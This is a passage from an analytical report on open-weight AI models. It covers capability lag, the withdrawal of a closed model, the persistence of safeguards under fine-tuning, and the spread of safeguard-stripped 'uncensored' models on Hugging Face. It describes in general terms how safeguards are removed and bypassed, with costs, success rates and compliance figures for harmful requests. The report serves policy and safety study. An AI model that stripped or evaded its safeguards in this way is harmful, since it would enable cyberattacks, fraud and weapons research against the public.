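| **Llama 3.1 405B** | 71 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 130 |
| **Kimi K3** | 95 |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro** | 64 |
| **Amazon Ergo** | 175 |

Other estimates are somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may better predict how a model will do on a company's own work. But that comparison predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the gap may have narrowed since.

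These figures exclude models that the laboratories keep to themselves, but this hardly matters here because customers can't buy those models.

A lag of three or four months is short enough to limit what a closed developer can charge for ordinary work. When Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the model cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on a widely used index, compared with 58 for Opus. A customer who faced a steep increase in Anthropic's prices would lose little by switching to Kimi. Whether this has kept prices down is unproven, since closed developers also compete with one another and their costs have been falling quickly.

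### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Customers can lose access to a closed model overnight, as Anthropic's did in June 2026. The company had released Claude Fable 5 and a related but more restricted model, Mythos 5, a few days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that an order received on June 12 barred every foreign national from using the two models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The order gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

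*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown in Fortune the next day. Euronews ran *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) under the words "wake-up call". The Korean news site Digital Today described growing calls among corporate clients to depend less on closed models, and renewed interest in models they could run themselves. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1 (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*).

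A company that ran open weights on its own hardware would have kept its model that evening. This is the main attraction for some users. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* says that running the models locally lets Chinese government, financial and military users work offline with classified data, with no foreign provider that could cut them off.

But in June, no downloadable model was as good as Fable 5. Kimi K3, released in July, was still behind, and Amazon's Ergo, released in December, reached a score that Fable 5 had already passed. Customers who wanted an alternative during those 19 days had to accept a weaker model, either an open one or one of Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect. The press reports also describe companies' intentions without showing how many moved, and Fable 5's quick return gave them less reason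 to.

Anthropic didn't want to withdraw the model, so the episode is weak evidence about whether open weights restrain developers. It is stronger evidence that open weights protect users from decisions made by others, in this case a government. A developer that switched off a model for commercial reasons would leave its customers in the same position.

### What DoorDash could replace, and how fast

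The most detailed evidence on how hard it is to leave a developer comes from a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Over seven months, the committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, about their use of Chinese open-weight models and reviewed internal records.

IANS reports that Chinese models helped Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that one of its customised Qwen models summarised around 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000. It estimated that replacing one model, which was part of a larger system, would take six months. It could switch away from most of its other uses of Chinese models almost immediately.

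The committees' Republican chairmen see this as growing dependence. They compare it to the network equipment that American carriers bought cheaply from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove that equipment. The chairmen argue that when companies adopt a technology because it is cheap, it can become costly to depend on and harder to replace.

DoorDash's own estimates don't fit this comparison well. It estimates that it could replace most of its models almost immediately and the hardest one in six months, which gives it a lot of freedom to leave. It could also keep running the old model during those six months without anyone's permission, which is when an old copy is most useful. The chairmen's warning about tracing the models is stronger, because a company may not know which Chinese model is inside a product it bought, and then it can't plan to replace it. The chairmen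 also have a reason to stress how hard these models are to remove, since their report argues for keeping the models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure.

### Who trains the next model

The chairmen's stronger argument is about future models. Their report says that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank generally critical of China, reports that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export controls on both closed and open models.

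Under such controls, DoorDash could keep running its 25 model families but would get no newer ones. After a year or two, it would have to choose between an ageing copy and whatever terms the remaining developers offered. On this view, open weights let users keep the models they have, while whoever pays for training controls future models. Developers also decide when to release the weights. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. For up to twelve days, anyone who wanted the model had to get it from a seller of Moonshot's choosing, and Moonshot could extend that period to six months for its next model.

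The counterargument is that users don't depend on any one developer's next release. If Moonshot delayed its weights, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Amazon could publish theirs, and users could move within months. Google and Meta lost their lead in downloads because such alternatives existed. With forking, a developer that treats its users badly may also lose them to a competitor built on its own model, since a newcomer can start from a rival's weights, as Cursor did, and skip the most expensive part of the work.

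This reply seems right as long as several developers keep releasing weights for their own reasons. It fails if they all stop at once, which might happen because they share some sources of support. According to Interconnects, the long-run future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, since training the next model takes revenue. The House report says that the leading Chinese developers are running at heavy losses, with help from state funds and subsidised computing. An investor who wants profits or a ministry that wants control could lead several of them to change their release policies in the same year.

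American users would then still have Ergo, which was about three months further behind than Kimi in December. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' 12 recommendations include a national effort to build American open-weight models. That effort would give those users more models to choose from. Without it, Amazon would face much less competition when setting the terms for Ergo's successor.

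## How long safeguards last in released weights

Someone with modest skill and a little money can remove most safeguards built into released weights. The strongest defence so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In the best public experiment, this withstood 10,000 steps of training meant to undo it (each step is one adjustment of the weights). But it works against only some kinds of danger, and the experiment used models much smaller than the leading ones.

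Companies such as Airbnb value open weights partly because they can train a copy further to suit their own work. A developer who releases weights can't allow this training while blocking training that removes safeguards.

### Why more training undoes a safeguard

A model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In safety training, which comes later and is much shorter, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts the weights until a refusal becomes the likely answer. This mostly affects when the model uses its abilities and leaves the abilities themselves in place.

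*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around what a model can already do. A small amount of further training is often enough to restore an ability that fine-tuning has hidden, because the model doesn't have to learn it from scratch.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. O'Brien and colleagues took models with safeguards against answering questions about biological threats and trained them on ordinary Wikipedia text. One type of safeguard, called circuit breaking, quickly stopped working. Nothing in the new training reinforced it, so the changes to the model's weights probably wore it away. Casper and colleagues report that merging and compressing models can also impair safeguards. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own support tickets therefore can't assume that the result is as safe as the original,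 and has to test it again.

### Leaving the material out

If safety training leaves the knowledge in place, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it at all. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach on knowledge related to biological weapons. They used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, as a stand-in for dangerous information. Experts wrote the test to cover harmless facts from neighbouring areas of biology.

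The researchers filtered the training data as follows:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. Around 92% of documents did not contain enough of them to need a closer look, and stayed in.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain unwanted material. The researchers removed those above a threshold.

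Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model, so cost is not a serious objection.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, the same design and 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a fragment of one). They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For a "strong filter" model, they skipped the third step and removed every document that the term search had flagged, 8% to 10% of the total. For a "weak filter" model, they used the classifier in the last phase of training so that harmless biology papers could stay in, and removed about 5% of the documents in that phase.

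For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful subjects while trying to preserve it on everything else. In some versions, they added a second method that disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad answers, then trains the model not to give them.

The results were hard to measure because a model can score 46% on the standard test by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side.

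Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking did about equally well. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version of the test, while circuit breaking had a slight advantage on ordinary multiple choice. Filtering lasted longer when the researchers trained the models further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had excluded. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as those with the other safeguards. Training on Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

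The researchers found no loss from the filter on 53 subjects outside biology, or on tests of common sense and reading. However, the filter was deliberately broad and removed many harmless documents, so it may have weakened the models in ways these tests don't cover.

The researchers also tried adding documents with false information about biological threats. This barely slowed later training and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing.

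### What a filter can't keep out

Ten thousand fine-tuning steps is many more than other safeguards withstand, but it is still a small amount of training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover fairly harmless knowledge. Material on real weapons would require rarer expertise. This is probably the best argument for filtering, because anyone who wants to restore the missing knowledge must already have it or find someone who does.

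A group has to restore the knowledge a filter removed only once, because others can download the result. If the work costs $200,000 and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is $20 per person. A filter that would deter any single user may therefore not deter a group that wants to publish the restored model.

A user can also supply the missing information directly. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the supplied text, so the two methods complement each other. However, none of the defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the text.

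O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can look up the right paper can read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a simple factual question, but less so for a long project, where the hard part is knowing what to look for and how to combine it. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search a subject better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. If so, a filtered model would give poor guidance even with a search engine, and filtering would protect better than the open-book test suggests.

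Filtering training data also seems to limit what a model knows without preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into behaving badly. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs precise facts to answer a question about virology, and that these come from a small share of documents, whereas it needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. The results so far fit this hypothesis.

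Hacking is even harder to filter out, because the knowledge needed to attack software is closely tied to the knowledge needed to defend it. A model that can't recognise a security flaw can't fix one. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate the two kinds of knowledge. They also report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is far more capable than the models in the experiment. Developers often don't publish how much they filtered, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

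The experiment's small scale is another reason for caution. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the models scored above 50% on the standard test, barely better than always picking the longest answer. Even the unfiltered model lacked expert knowledge, so filtering had less to keep out than it would in a leading model. A more capable model might also infer some of the missing facts from the harmless documents that remain.

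### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers have to filter data before or during the most expensive part of training. For finished models, researchers have proposed dozens of other methods. Some are meant to make a model unlearn a subject. Others simulate hostile training before release and adjust the weights to make such training less effective.

| Safeguard | What the developer does | How well it withstands further training | Main weakness |
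|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal training** | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | Often fails within dozens of steps | The underlying ability remains |
| **Circuit breaking** | Scrambles internal activity on harmful subjects | Can fail even after harmless fine-tuning | Wears off quickly |
| **Tamper-resistant unlearning** | Tries to erase a subject so that it is hard to relearn | Several hundred steps in outside tests | Longer resistance tends to damage fluency and general knowledge |
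| **Data filtering** | Keeps a subject out of the training data | Up to 10,000 steps in its developers' own tests | Users can supply the missing information |
| **False documents** | Teaches incorrect facts about a subject | Little or no better than filtering alone | Can improve the model's guesses |

Casper and colleagues found a large gap between how well inventors say these methods hold up and what others can confirm. Inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attacked the same kinds of safeguards, even the best gave way after several hundred training steps. One step usually covers several examples, which explains only part of the gap. Inventors naturally test the attacks their method was built to stop, while outsiders are free to try others.

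Deep Ignorance should face the same scrutiny. Its researchers chose their own attacks, and they say stronger ones probably exist. O'Brien and Casper are the first two names on both papers, so the later paper's favourable view of filtering isn't independent. Still, the Deep Ignorance researchers released their models and code, which lets others check the result, and their attacks were larger than those in the earlier studies they compared.

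Casper and colleagues conclude that further training can undo any safeguard with enough data, and that a developer can only hope to make this burdensome enough. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also lists easier removal of safeguards as a drawback of open weights. Safeguards can still be useful. One that takes a specialist a week to remove will stop many people who would have used an unprotected model on impulse, as long as no specialist has published a copy without it.

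### Testing the worst case before release

Because outsiders can retrain a model once its weights are released, its behaviour on release day is a poor guide to what it might eventually help someone do. A developer can get a better idea by running a worst-case test before release, in which it trains private copies of the model for dangerous tasks and measures how capable they become. It then compares the results with a limit it set in advance and with other models that people can already use. If the copies are too capable, the developer can withhold the weights.

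In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the weights.

The comparison with existing open-weight models is the more debatable part. Releasing a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available, but each release also becomes part of the comparison for the next. Several developers could each release a slightly more dangerous model and all pass, even if the last model would have failed against those available when the first came out. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's threshold avoids this, provided the company doesn't raise it.

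Even a worst-case test gives only a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve. Someone may later retrain the same published weights with a better method or better data, so the developer should probably leave a generous margin below the limit.

Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model, other than OpenAI's, whose developer had reported such a test before release, and the practice was still uncommon in mid-2026. There is no standard procedure for these tests, so a company could choose a weak attack and report a reassuring result.

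OpenAI's result was reassuring because gpt-oss wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous, not because its safeguards held. As open-weight models improve, developers will be less able to rely on limited capability to keep them safe.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai seems to have reached that point with GLM-5.3. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that it delayed the weights by about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. It also planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told them that, as far as he knew, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

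The delay didn't produce lasting safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against the safeguarded Claude models tested. These figures are for bypassing safeguards, which doesn't necessarily require changing the weights. In *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about the analysis, Vonk (2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200.

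GLM-5.3's safeguards matter because the model is so capable at hacking. Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected users because of its hacking ability. According to Vonk's summary, both models had 410 attempts at building a complete attack from a known flaw in a browser component. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, succeeded in none.

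Anthropic sells models that compete with Z.ai's, and it benefits if customers think open weights are dangerous. But its account of GLM-5.3's ability has independent support. Fasano and colleagues cite an assessment in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. The finding on safeguards also fits earlier tests of GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called that model's performance on safeguards and security mixed. The nonprofit SaferAI found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2 had so few built-in safeguards to remove that it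 hardly matters how long they would last.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the alarm is overdone. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports his observation that by October 6, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert sees this as a reason not to ban open models. It does count against the idea that such a release leads to immediate disaster, but attackers rarely announce which model they used, investigators may be unable to tell, and a month is a short time to plan and discover a major intrusion. Fasano and colleagues also accept that the same abilities can help people who defend computer systems, so the overall effect could take years to judge.

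GLM-5.3 also made another company's restriction less effective. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public so that trusted defenders could use it first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But within five months, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was almost as good at building attacks. Withholding a model can therefore give defenders a head start, but only until another developer releases something similar.

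### Closed models that offer fine-tuning

Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private version on them, and the customer uses it through the provider's servers. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have weakened safeguards through these services too. It may seem unfair to single out open models if the weights of closed models are just as easy to change.

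The weakness in the weights is indeed much the same, but the provider of a closed model keeps control of the altered copy:

| | Closed model with a fine-tuning service | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | The provider can check the customer's identity, inspect the examples and refuse the job | The developer doesn't know that anyone is training the model |
| **After training** | The provider can test the new version before the customer uses it | The developer never sees the new version |
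| **During use** | The provider's filters and monitoring still apply | The user can leave them out |
| **After misuse** | The provider can ban the customer and withdraw the version | The copy keeps working |
| **When someone finds a flaw** | The provider can repair the model for everyone | The developer can publish new weights, but users can keep the old ones |

A provider can also give different customers different abilities. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering a closed model's training data, then connecting the model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted researchers. The filtered model can still use information it is given, which is a weakness in released weights but useful here.

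None of this makes a fine-tuning service safe by default. Customers can disguise harmful training examples, and Casper and colleagues describe reliable detection as an unsolved problem. A provider might notice the misuse only after the model has given dangerous help, when it is too late to take that help back. A careless provider may also not bother to pay for inspection and monitoring. So a closed model from such a provider could be more dangerous than an open-weight model with little dangerous knowledge.

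But a provider that discovers its mistake can still limit the damage by withdrawing the dangerous version as quickly as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026.

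## How modified models spread and why they persist

When someone deliberately removes a model's built-in safeguards and shares the modified version, nobody can withdraw it once other people have copies. Hugging Face hosts thousands of these modified models, and people have repackaged them an average of about 2.4 times each. The site can delete copies and make the rest harder to find, but anyone who still has a copy can post it again.

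### The supply on Hugging Face

The most detailed count comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by an AI security company that covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, that people use to advertise missing safeguards. They also went through everything that 15 prolific makers of modified models had posted. This gave them 17,727 repositories, which GPT-5 sorted as follows:

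| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| **Original modified models** | 3,471 |
| **Compressed copies of modified models** | 8,164 |
| **Merges with other models** | 547 |
| **Malicious datasets** | 178 |
| **False matches** | 5,367 |

Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and the researchers did not estimate how many modified models their search had missed.

The number of copies per model varies widely around the average of 2.4. One maker's 192 models had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Without that maker, the average drops to about 1.9.

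Most people who remove safeguards from models leave it to others to post compressed copies. At least 1,055 accounts had posted an original modified model and at least 1,011 had posted compressed copies, but only 24% of the accounts that posted originals had also posted copies. About 61% of the accounts that posted originals had posted only one. Copying is much more concentrated, and three accounts posted 52% of the copies, with one of them posting 36%. That account runs a partly automated conversion service and takes requests from the public. Another had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 364 of which had their safeguards removed. Some of the copying is therefore a by-product of ordinary conversion work, and would probably continue even if nobody involved cared about safeguards.

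Companies also help spread modified models. One company that sells access to AI models commissioned a modified version of a Mistral model, and hobbyists then made 73 copies of it.

Removing safeguards used to require someone who understood a model's internals and could write the necessary code. A free program released in late 2025 reduced the job to one command. People posted about 89 original modified models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, removing safeguards can take just a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that a $400 laptop was enough.

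The program probably explains much of the increase, but perhaps not all of it. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, people made about 155 models a month in other or unknown ways, still well above 89. Some of those 155 may also have come from the program, since there was no sign of how the makers of 21% of all originals had removed the safeguards.

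### How well the modifications work

A model labeled "uncensored" may still refuse requests. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. The requests included making drugs at home, writing a phishing script aimed at elderly people and spreading false news. Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to judge whether each answer complied at least in part, then judged 300 of the answers by hand and disagreed with GPT-5 on 0.3% of them.

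In the October 2025 paper, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Sokhansanj published a two-page correction in January 2026, which readers who need exact percentages may also want to check. 10a Labs cites an earlier version of the paper, in which modified models complied with 74.1% of requests.

The gap is large enough that a few percentage points hardly matter, but the averages combine very different cases. One of the five unmodified models complied with 39% of requests, and the other four averaged only about 14%. Some requests counted as unsafe because they broke Chinese rules, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence. On plainly harmful instructions, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Modified models with 14 billion weights sometimes complied as often as models several times larger, so a home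 user loses little compliance by choosing a small one.

Sokhansanj did not test whether the answers were correct, however, and a model that complies with a request can still produce a recipe that doesn't work.

### Why the counts differ

Sokhansanj also counted the modified models on Hugging Face, as did two news reports. In May 2026, NPR gave a figure for models modified by one popular method that edits the weights directly to suppress refusals. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), in the AI publication Transformer, gave a figure for July.

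| Source | Date of count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sokhansanj** | September 2025 | Text models with terms such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" in their names, tags or descriptions | 8,608 |
| **10a Labs** | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets that GPT-5 accepted | 12,360 |
| **NPR** | May 2026 | Models modified by the one popular method | Over 6,000 |
| **Stokel-Walker** | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | Over 6,500 |

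The figures in the last column fall by about half in the spring of 2026 because the later counts rely on fewer labels, and many uploaders use other words or none. NPR's figure reflects rapid growth from 2024, when Hugging Face had only about 600 models of that type.

Sokhansanj's count, by contrast, probably includes some models whose safeguards nobody touched, because it included a search for "roleplay" and Sokhansanj did not check each result. 10a Labs did check its matches, and rejected 30% of them. On the other hand, Sokhansanj left out image generators and stopped counting before the new program made modification easy.

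The closest estimate of how many times people had removed a model's safeguards and posted the result by March 2026 is about 3,500, the number of originals. The 12,360 repositories are a better measure of how much Hugging Face would have to delete to remove them all. Either way, modified models are a small part of the site. Sokhansanj's 8,608 were about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models there at the time.

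### What downloads show about use and harm

By September 2025, people had downloaded the models in Sokhansanj's sample a total of 43.1 million times. A single ordinary model, one of the smaller members of Alibaba's Qwen family, had nearly as many downloads, at 38.4 million.

Neither figure is a count of people. One person may download a model again for each new rented server, or save it to a laptop once and use it daily for years. Hugging Face also shows no download count for some repositories, and it can't count copies people download from other sites.

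Download counts do not clearly show which copies matter. Sokhansanj found that compressed models made up almost half of the repositories but only a tenth of the downloads. That share of downloads is probably too low, because Sokhansanj identified compressed models by their labels, which uploaders often leave out, and one account that specialises in repackaging had 21.5% of all downloads. If the share were accurate, many of the 8,164 copies that 10a Labs counted would serve mainly as backups.

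10a Labs searched GitHub for evidence of use. From 44,705 results, it identified 1,643 applications that used a modified model, recommended one or chose one by default. It classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous.

Neither of these two categories allows for a harmless application, although 37% of the programs were general chatbots and 16% processed documents. The malicious category also includes content that exploits the absence of safeguards, even if it isn't criminal. The applications averaged about seven stars each, so most seem to have received little attention. They show what people tried to build with modified models, but not whether anyone used the applications to hurt someone.

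New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began before the new program multiplied the supply of modified models, around the time a second registry made them easy to install. That registry appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. One family of modified models, available from the registry by default, powers 30% of the applications. Convenience seems to have mattered more to these programmers than having thousands of models to choose from.

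Direct evidence of harm is scarce because no provider can see what people ask a model that runs on their own computers. NPR collected several anecdotes. Some users of X said they had made pornography. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack in the United States. On a crime forum, someone recommended the program that removes safeguards to a user who wanted to make scam calls. These anecdotes show that some dangerous people are interested in modified models, but not how much the models help them. Security researchers and police officers also have legitimate uses for these models, such as simulating attacks.

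### Copies that need no maintainer

A software fork usually falls out of use when its maintainers leave. Other programs change around it, someone finds a security flaw, and its users have to move elsewhere, as the users of tokio-tar did in 2025. A modified model has much less that can break. The software needed to run it also runs ordinary models, so plenty of people have a reason to maintain that software. The 61% of makers who posted only one modified model had already done all the work their users needed.

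A little arithmetic shows why copies matter. Suppose a registry has a 90% chance of finding and deleting any given copy, and that each copy's fate is independent of the others'. With n copies, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

| Copies | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| **1** | 10% |
| **3** | 27% |
| **10** | 65% |
| **20** | 88% |

The maker whose models had more than nine copies each is close to the third row. A registry that searches for a model's name can find many copies at once, so real takedowns are not independent, and the chance of survival on any one site may be lower than in the table. The chance of survival off the site is much higher, because thousands of people may have the file on their own drives, where no registry can delete it, and any of them can upload it again under a new name.

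Modified models become outdated just as unmodified copies do, but how much this matters to a criminal depends on the task. A model that could write a convincing scam email in 2024 can still write one today, although people may have become warier. An old model is less useful for attacking an up-to-date browser, because developers have fixed many of the flaws described in its training data.

The most capable modified models are therefore new ones, and their makers depend on developers to keep releasing weights. Sokhansanj found that the number of modified models jumped after major releases and grew more slowly in 2025, when fewer notable models came out. By early October 2026, little more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, at least one modified version made for hacking had already been posted on Hugging Face and taken down.

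### Failed recalls

Developers have tried to take back their own models, with little success. In April 2024 a Microsoft team released a family of open-weight models called WizardLM-2 and deleted it about a day later. The team said it had forgotten a required test for toxic output and promised to release the models again after completing the test. But people had already downloaded them, and some posted copies on Hugging Face. The largest model's licence, Apache 2.0, allowed people to redistribute it.

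Nobody had removed safety restrictions from WizardLM-2, and it may have been no more dangerous than other models of its time. The recall still failed, even though a large company issued it within a day of the release. A few months later, Runway took down Stable Diffusion 1.5, but other people put the weights back up.

A registry that announces a ban in advance may prompt people to make copies. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, the image-model sharing site Civitai said it would ban models that imitate real people. It gave uploaders a short time before it removed them from the site. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised on Discord to save the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* noted that the models were still there more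 than a week after that report.

The ban made the models harder to find, because Civitai stopped offering them and anyone who wanted them had to find out where they had been moved. But the volunteers who moved them needed only one other registry that would host them.

### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face has the authority to remove far more modified models than it does. Stokel-Walker reports that the company's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, says in its summary *Hugging Face Content Policy* that Hugging Face can also suspend accounts that break the rules and judge models case by case, even when they fall outside the listed categories.

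The policy leaves a gap between removing a safeguard and designing a model for attacks. A modified model will help with a cyberattack, but it will also answer a novelist's question about poisons, so its maker can say it was meant for uses like the novelist's.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 and another modified GLM-5.3, which was available to anyone who accepted some conditions. Other accounts also openly advertised models for hacking. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

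If the name was the reason, makers can get around the rule by uploading the same weights with a blander description. A consistent rule would have to depend on what a model does. Hugging Face could test suspicious uploads with a set of harmful requests, much as Sokhansanj did, but it would still have to decide how much compliance is too much, and some unmodified models already refuse very little.

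According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. Outsiders can then see what people object to, but anyone who wants the model can also see that they should download it soon.

### What a takedown achieves

10a Labs argues that Hugging Face would achieve more by acting against the accounts that repackage models than against those that modify them. Many accounts modify models, and most post only once, but three accounts made more than half of the repackaged copies. The argument was partly tested when one of the three disappeared from the site after the researchers had collected their data, along with its 936 copies, about 11% of the total. 10a Labs says that copies of these models persist elsewhere but doesn't report how many, so it is unclear how much the disappearance reduced supply.

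Even if all three accounts disappeared, most of the originals would remain, and someone else could convert them again with the same free software. The converted versions might be back within weeks. A registry would have to keep removing copies as they appeared, and it may not want to do that for a small part of its collection.

But an incomplete takedown can still be worthwhile. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this was different from offering finished models to everyone. The growth in applications supports his point, since it followed easier installation rather than the larger supply of models. If a modified model is missing from the main registries, some people will give up, and others will use an older or weaker one.

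Takedowns probably matter least for small models, which anyone can now modify at home in minutes. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs found. Takedowns should matter more for a model like GLM-5.3, whose safeguards cost about $1,200 to remove by Vonk's estimate and whose weights are too large for most people to store and share casually. Large models also have the most dangerous abilities, so a registry with limited staff should probably start with them.

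The developer of the program that automates the removal of safeguards told NPR about plans to keep the program available if platforms such as Hugging Face take down modified models.

### Nvidia's purchase

The chipmaker Nvidia, a much larger company, may soon decide what Hugging Face removes. On September 2, 2026, it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, including up to $1 billion to retain staff. The sale has not closed, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that Nvidia still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

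Nvidia promised in its announcement that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face co-founder Clem Delangue described the plan as an "independently neutral platform" within Nvidia, according to DW. Neither statement settles what will happen to modified models, because Hugging Face could accept models from every developer and still ban models without safeguards.

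Nvidia has conflicting incentives. It sells chips used to run models, so it gains when people download more models. But it has far more to lose than Hugging Face did if a government blames one of these models for an attack. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that the company warned of possible government restrictions on open-source AI and on models from China. Such restrictions could also affect modified models, 38% of which come from Chinese originals by 10a Labs' count.

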